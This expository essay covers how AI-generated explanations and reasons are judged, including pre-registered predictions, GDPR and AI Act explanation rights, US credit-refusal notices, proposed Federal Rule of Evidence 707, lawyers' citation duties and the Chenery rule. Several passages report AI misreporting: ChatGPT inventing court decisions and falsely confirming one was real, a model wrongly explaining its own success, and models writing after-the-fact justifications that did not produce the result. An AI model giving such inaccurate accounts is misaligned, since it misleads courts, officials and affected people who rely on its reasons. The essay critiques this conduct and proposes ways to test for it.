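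Scientists guard against invented reasons by registering their predictions before they see the results. Naboulsi registered a prediction that further training would increase invented citations most for questions about real but obscure works. Instead, invented citations became much more common for every kind of question. Without the registered prediction, Naboulsi could easily have presented that general rise as what the theory had predicted.

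An AI agent can do the same if software stores its timestamped prediction before the agent runs an experiment. Chacón Sartori could tell that a model's explanation of its own success was wrong because the model had predicted which measurement would change. A stored prediction stops the model from fitting its reason to the result, though it can't show that the model acted for that reason.

Registration takes time and makes researchers less flexible. Naboulsi planned to test 23 models, first ran 12 and later added three, and had to document each departure from the plan. One registered check, meant to show whether the scoring program was merely counting citations, was also too weak because it still allowed comparisons between answers with one citation and answers with none. Naboulsi noticed this afterwards and compared only answers with equal numbers of citations, which revealed that the program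 had favored answers with more citations.

### In defense of late reasons

The better check in that study was itself an afterthought, and it corrected a conclusion that the planned check would have left unchanged. Reasons that people think of late can be good, and looking for them can expose mistakes. Judges sometimes reach a decision quickly and then find that the opinion "won't write" because the law doesn't support what they wanted to say. An assistant that answers "60 days" from memory, then looks for a statute to cite and finds one that sets the limit at 30, can likewise change its answer.

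Reasons also give other people something to challenge. The landlord's lawyer can't argue with a number, but can point out that the statute exempts furnished rooms. As with formal proofs, someone who can judge the argument doesn't need to know whether the AI came up with it before or after reaching its conclusion.

Critics can accept all this and still worry that readers who can't judge the argument will see a strong case and be unable to tell what the writer left out. This is one reason to be wary of explanations that officials produce only after someone challenges a decision.

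Searching for reasons after answering can correct mistakes only if the answer can still change, and developers can measure whether it does. Suppose an assistant answers 1,000 questions from memory, gets 50 wrong, and then searches for sources. The search is useful if it changes 40 of the wrong answers and few of the right ones. If it changes none and every answer still comes with a citation, the search only makes the answers look better supported.

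The tenant can try something similar by asking the assistant for the best case that her notice period is 30 days. If it cites a city ordinance it hadn't mentioned before, she has learned something she needed to know, and it doesn't matter that the assistant found the ordinance only after answering.

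## What do current rules require, and can compliance be tested?

The law already entitles people to a justification in some situations. Depending on the rule, this may mean an explanation, a track record of accuracy, an accurate citation or timely reasons.

| Rule | What it demands | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | An explanation of a fully automated decision | In force |
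| EU AI Act, Article 86 | An explanation of a high-risk AI system's role in a decision | In force since August 2026, or not until December 2027, depending on how one reads the Act |
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | Specific reasons for refusing credit | In force, but without the regulator's guidance on algorithms |
| Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | Proof that AI evidence is reliable | Proposed, not adopted |
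| Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 11 | A reasonable inquiry before a lawyer relies on a legal authority | In force |
| The *Chenery* rule | That US agencies defend decisions on the reasons they gave at the time | In force |

### The procedure actually applied

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer, known in court papers as CK, on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved" when a computer alone makes a decision that seriously affects them. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given equal weight to certain social and demographic facts about her, and sent her a score that indicated very good credit.

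An Austrian court found that the firm had not explained enough, but the city of Vienna declined to enforce the ruling. CK sued, and a Vienna court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) what the firm had to explain to her. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU held that she could demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough.

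The word "actually" means the explanation must be faithful, so a clear account of some other procedure isn't enough. Dun & Bradstreet has to explain how it arrived at the result that led to the refusal, not just the favorable score it sent her.

However, a short explanation is hard for its recipient to check. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had proposed that Dun & Bradstreet also hand over its formula, the value it gave CK on each factor, and a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers. CK could then have checked whether the formula produced the scores. The CJEU did not guarantee her access to this information. If a firm objects that information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the person may see. Austria can't impose a general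 rule that excludes trade secrets from disclosure.

CK could tell that something was wrong because the explanation contradicted the refusal. A false explanation that fits the result is harder to expose. The CJEU mentions one kind of explanation that would help, which tells people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. An authority with access to the program can test such a counterfactual explanation by changing the entry and running the program again, but the firm can still choose which changes to mention.

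Suppose a lender used a language model to decide on a loan and gave the applicant's short time at her address as the reason for refusing her. Because the model's answers vary, the authority would have to run it many times on both the original application and a copy that lists a longer residence. If the model rejected the original in 95 of 100 runs and the copy in 93, length of residence probably made little difference, even if it sounded like a sensible reason.

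### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR right, this one applies even when a human makes the final decision using the system's output. It covers most of the uses that the Act lists as high-risk. Leaseurope, a trade association for the leasing industry, notes that the right covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

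Article 86 doesn't contain the words "actually applied". A bank might write that its system produced a risk score, which an officer considered along with the applicant's income and debts. This statement is intelligible and may be true, but it doesn't tell the applicant how much the score mattered. An investigator could find out by counting how often officers depart from the score. If they followed it in 998 of 1,000 cases, including many where the other facts supported a different decision, "considered" would badly understate the system's role. The CJEU may well interpret Article 86 as it did the GDPR, since an explanation that misdescribes the system's role is hardly meaningful.

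It is less clear when the right begins. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The EU then postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the law firm VdA. *Digital Omnibus AI*, a guide by the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte, says the postponement covers the requirements in Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and warns companies not to assume that every deadline has moved. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so it appears to apply now. But Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. A company could therefore argue that Article 86 has no high-risk systems to cover until December 2027. Until someone settles this, anyone refused a loan by a program would be wise to rely on the GDPR as well.

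### Reasons for refusing credit

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulation B, which implements it, requires the reasons to be specific and to include the principal ones. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. (The Act covers credit, so it would help the tenant if a bank refused her a loan, but usually not if a letting agency refused her a flat.)

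The official commentary on Regulation B requires lenders to describe accurately the factors "actually considered or scored". A lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out a principal reason, even one whose connection to repayment isn't obvious. The commentary therefore also requires faithfulness, but the notice can give very little detail. A lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether the applicant's was too short or why it matters.

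The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued two circulars about algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, the 2022 circular said that lenders using complex algorithms must still disclose the specific principal reasons for refusing credit. The second said that lenders could not pick reasons from the CFPB's sample checklist if those reasons were inaccurate (CFPB, 2023). The CFPB withdrew both circulars on May 12, 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Morgan Lewis' *CFPB Guidance Tracker Rescinded & Remaining* lists the documents still active in April 2026, and none has a title about credit-refusal notices.

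The withdrawal did not repeal the Act, Regulation B or the official commentary, and a lender still can't excuse itself by saying its model is too complicated to explain. People can also sue lenders directly, as a lawyer points out on The Consumer Finance Podcast's *Regulatory Rollback*, so courts can enforce the duty whatever the regulator's current priorities.

Some breaches are easy to prove once a court has the scoring program. If a notice gives "length of residence" as a reason and the program never used it, the notice is wrong. It is much harder to prove that a lender picked the wrong principal reasons, because the commentary accepts several ways of choosing them. One compares the applicant with people who only just passed, and another with all applicants. These invented figures are for an applicant who scored 40 points when the pass mark was 65:

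| Factor | Her points | Average of people who just passed | Average of all applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 20 | 30 | 45 |
| Payment history | 15 | 30 | 32 |
| Length of residence | 5 | 8 | 10 |

She did worst on payment history when compared with people who just passed (15 points below), and worst on income when compared with all applicants (25 points below). Both methods of comparison are accepted, so either factor can count as her main reason. But raising her payment history to the average of all applicants would bring her to only 57 points, while raising her income to the average would bring her to exactly 65. A notice that named payment history first would comply with the rule but could lead her to improve the wrong factor.

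A real notice would probably mention both, since the commentary suggests that up to four reasons can be useful. But with hundreds of factors, the two methods could produce very different lists. If the model doesn't simply add up points, the lender also has to choose a feature-importance method, which raises the problems described earlier with filling in missing answers. False reasons are therefore easier to catch under the rule than badly chosen ones.

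### Reliability in court

US federal courts already have a test of reliability for human experts. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, the party calling an expert must show that it is more likely than not that the testimony:

1. will help the judge or jury,
2. rests on sufficient facts or data,
3. comes from reliable principles and methods, and
4. applies them reliably to the case.

The rule also covers AI tools that an expert uses. But a witness who isn't an expert may simply report what a computer produced. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces an abstract in which Jeffrey Bellin writes that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded that the defendant did it.

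Proposed Rule 707 was meant to close this gap. Under the version published in August 2025, "machine-generated evidence" offered without an expert would have to pass the same four tests if the same evidence from a person would count as expert testimony. The proposal exempted "simple scientific instruments", such as thermometers.

The drafters' note tells judges to consider whether the training data represent the population involved in the case, and whether anyone has validated the process in "circumstances sufficiently similar to the case at hand". The note leaves judges to decide which past cases count as similar, which is the generality problem. Suppose a face-recognition program wrongly matches two different people once in 10,000 comparisons. That error rate is impressive if the police compare one suspect with one photograph, but if they search a database of a million other people, they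 should expect about 100 false matches. A validation study of the first task would be of little use in judging the second unless someone did this calculation.

### Must anyone be able to explain it?

The note also says that if nobody can explain how a process reached its result, the judge should usually find that its reliability hasn't been shown. The party offering the evidence can overcome this with support such as validation studies that show a low error rate. A judge on the committee that oversees federal rules asked how a jury could hear evidence without an explanation of how it was produced, especially when someone's liberty was at stake. Daniel Capra, the law professor who assists the committee with its drafts, answered by comparing such a system to a police dog, according to minutes compiled by the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026). Nobody knows how a dog reached its conclusion,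 he said, but a court can admit the evidence if handlers trained the dog properly and it has been accurate in, say, 800 situations.

This is close to pure reliabilism, and the figure is quite demanding. By the rule of thumb for clean records, 800 correct results without an error put the error rate below about 0.4%, if the situations resembled the one in court. The record is less reassuring if the handler knew where the drugs were during the trials, because the dog may have been responding to the handler. An AI system can get the same kind of hidden help if the test cases were in its training data.

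### For and against Rule 707

The advisory committee counted 59 comments on the proposal. Three supported it without reservation, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it.

Paul Grimm, a former federal judge, and Maura Grossman, a computer science professor and lawyer, strongly supported the proposed rule. They argued that parties often call the wrong person to vouch for technical evidence, and that the rule would stop them from using an unqualified witness to avoid Rule 702. The American College of Trial Lawyers endorsed it for similar reasons. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association thought the problem was already occurring, especially in criminal cases.

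Opponents objected to the rule for different reasons. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) objected that "machine-generated evidence" literally includes a computer printout. The committee replied that the rule covered only output that amounts to an expert opinion, but most commenters thought the term too broad. Lawyers for Civil Justice, which represents defense lawyers and companies, found the rule too permissive because it might let in AI opinions without an expert. The Federal Magistrate Judges Association preferred to see what problems arose first. In a letter described in Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the Justice Department predicted that the rule would "create problems where few problems currently exist".

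The small number of known problems is a weak objection to the rule. If courts admit unreliable AI output without testing it, nobody will discover that it was unreliable, so we would expect few known failures even if the problem were common. The rule's cost is a better objection. A person suing over a small sum may not be able to afford an expert to validate a program, and the committee concedes in its note that the standard will ordinarily be impossible to meet without one.

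On May 7, 2026, the committee decided not to go ahead for now. *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026) sets out a new draft that refers to "artificial intelligence" instead of machines, requires notice to the other side, and ordinarily requires an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the evidence. Other proof of reliability could be enough only "in exceptional circumstances." The new note also covers whether independent evaluators and the opposing party can get access to the system. Such access would make the test far more meaningful, since a developer's own error rates are hard to challenge from outside.

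The new draft would need another round of public comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) reports that any version is more than three years from taking effect. The committee scheduled a symposium for October 2026 on whether a rule was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

Bellin would instead extend the definition of hearsay to cover AI statements. The hearsay rule generally stops witnesses from repeating what somebody else told them, with many exceptions for statements that courts have reason to trust. Bellin would use those exceptions to decide which AI statements to admit. The committee had thought hearsay a poor fit, because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine an AI process. That is true of a program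 that only outputs a match, but a lawyer could at least ask a chatbot the same question in different words and show the jury any contradictions. Consistent answers would prove much less, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

The two approaches correspond to the two ways people treat chatbots. The hearsay proposal treats the AI as an informant who may or may not be reliable, while Rule 707 treats it as an instrument or expert method that someone has to validate.

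### Lawyers' duty to check citations

Courts have had less trouble dealing with lawyers who rely on AI. Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, lawyers who sign a court filing certify that they have made a reasonable inquiry and that existing law, or a serious argument for changing it, supports their legal claims. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 after they cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real, and it answered yes.

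Some judges added their own requirements. In 2023 Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they hadn't used generative AI to draft a filing or that a person would check any AI-drafted text against print reporters or traditional legal databases. The federal appeals court that covers Texas proposed a similar certificate but dropped it in 2024, leaving lawyers' existing duties in place.

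These rules require only citation correctness, meaning that the cited case exists and supports the point. A judge doesn't care whether a chatbot found the case before or after it wrote the argument. A breach is therefore easy to prove, because the opposing lawyer can look up the case and has every reason to do so. A real case that doesn't quite support the argument takes longer to expose, but lawyers have always checked each other's work for that.

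A promise to check is harder to enforce than a rule against false citations. A lawyer who falsely certifies that a person has checked everything will be caught only if a citation turns out to be wrong.

Rule 707 would usefully put the burden of proof on the party offering AI-generated evidence, because the court would exclude the evidence unless that party showed that its AI was reliable. Under the GDPR and the credit rules, people usually have to suspect that an explanation is false before anyone tests it, and a convincing false explanation gives them no reason to suspect it.

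### The reasons given at the time

In US administrative law, a court must judge an agency's action on the grounds the agency gave at the time, not on reasons it thought of afterwards. The Supreme Court applied this rule in *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). Managers of a utility company had bought shares in it during a reorganization. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) refused to let them exchange those shares for stock in the new company on the same terms as other shareholders, because it thought earlier court decisions forbade this. The Court held that they didn't. The SEC also defended its order by citing its experience with such reorganizations, but the Court refused to consider this because the SEC hadn't relied on that experience when it made the order.

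The SEC was free to decide again. It reached the same result for reasons of its own, and the Court upheld the new decision in 1947. So the rule allows an agency to find better reasons, but the agency must take responsibility for them in a new decision.

The Court applied the rule in *DHS v. Regents* (2020). In 2017 the Department of Homeland Security had ended DACA, a program that protected from deportation people who were brought to the country illegally as children. The department explained briefly that the program was unlawful. Nine months later a new secretary added policy reasons in a second memo but did not make a new decision. The Court refused to consider the added reasons. It sent the matter back to the department because the original memo hadn't addressed keeping part of the program or how far people had come to depend on it. In dissent, Justice Kavanaugh argued that the rule should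 exclude only arguments that an agency's lawyers invent for a court case, not later explanations by the agency's head.

Suppose an official at the Social Security Administration uses an AI system to help decide a claim for disability benefits. To apply *Chenery* in a useful way, the agency would need to:

1. save the version of the model, its instructions, the documents it received and everything it wrote,
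2. have the official state the reasons for the decision and adopt them before it takes effect, and
3. defend the decision in court on those reasons alone, without running the model again to get a better explanation.

A breach of the third requirement would be easy to spot, because anyone could compare the agency's arguments in court with the saved reasons. The accountability experiments also give some support to making officials state their reasons early, though the experiments suggest officials should do this before they have settled on an answer.

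But *Chenery* concerns when an agency gave its reasons, not whether those reasons produced the decision. A model can recommend rejecting a claim and then write a justification. If the official signs both together, the justification is on the record in time, even if it played no part in the recommendation.

Courts do occasionally look beyond the record. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the secretary of commerce said he had added a citizenship question to the census to help enforce the Voting Rights Act. The evidence showed that he had wanted the question from early on and had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court found the stated reason "contrived" and sent the decision back. Such cases are rare because courts have long been reluctant to question officials about their private thinking.

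Part of that reluctance comes from respect for another branch of government, which is no reason to leave software unexamined. An auditor could restore the model's saved input, change the medical finding that supposedly decided the claim, and see whether the recommendation changed. The auditor could also ask the model to justify the opposite result from the same file. If that justification were just as convincing, the first would be poor evidence of what had led to the rejection. Neither test would show what the official was thinking, and an official who approves whatever the model recommends may have no reasons of their own.

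Scholars disagree about how much agencies would have to explain. Cary Coglianese and David Lehr argued in *Transparency and Algorithmic Governance* (2019) that agencies can meet their duty to give reasons by explaining what an algorithm is for, describing how it works in general and showing that it performs as intended. They thought the law did not require a full account of the algorithm's internal workings. Ryan Calo and Danielle Citron were more doubtful in *The Automated Administrative State* (2021). They argued that legislatures give agencies power largely because of their expertise, and that agencies undermine that justification when they hand decisions to systems they don't understand.

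Coglianese and Lehr's answer works better for an agency's choice of a system than for its decision on one person's claim. Regulation B doesn't let a bank give the kind of reason that amounts to "Our validated program gave you a low score," and it seems odd to let a government office give it when refusing someone disability benefits. The claimant can dispute only the program as a whole.

In *Algorithmic Accountability in the Administrative State* (2020), David Freeman Engstrom and Daniel Ho proposed a way to measure an AI system's influence. An agency would have officials decide a random sample of cases without the system, then compare the results with those of officials who use it. Suppose officials working alone approve 40% of 1,000 claims, and officials with the system approve 31% of another 1,000. A gap that large would very rarely occur by chance, so the system is changing decisions.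 If the officials' written reasons never mention the system, those reasons are incomplete, whenever they were written.
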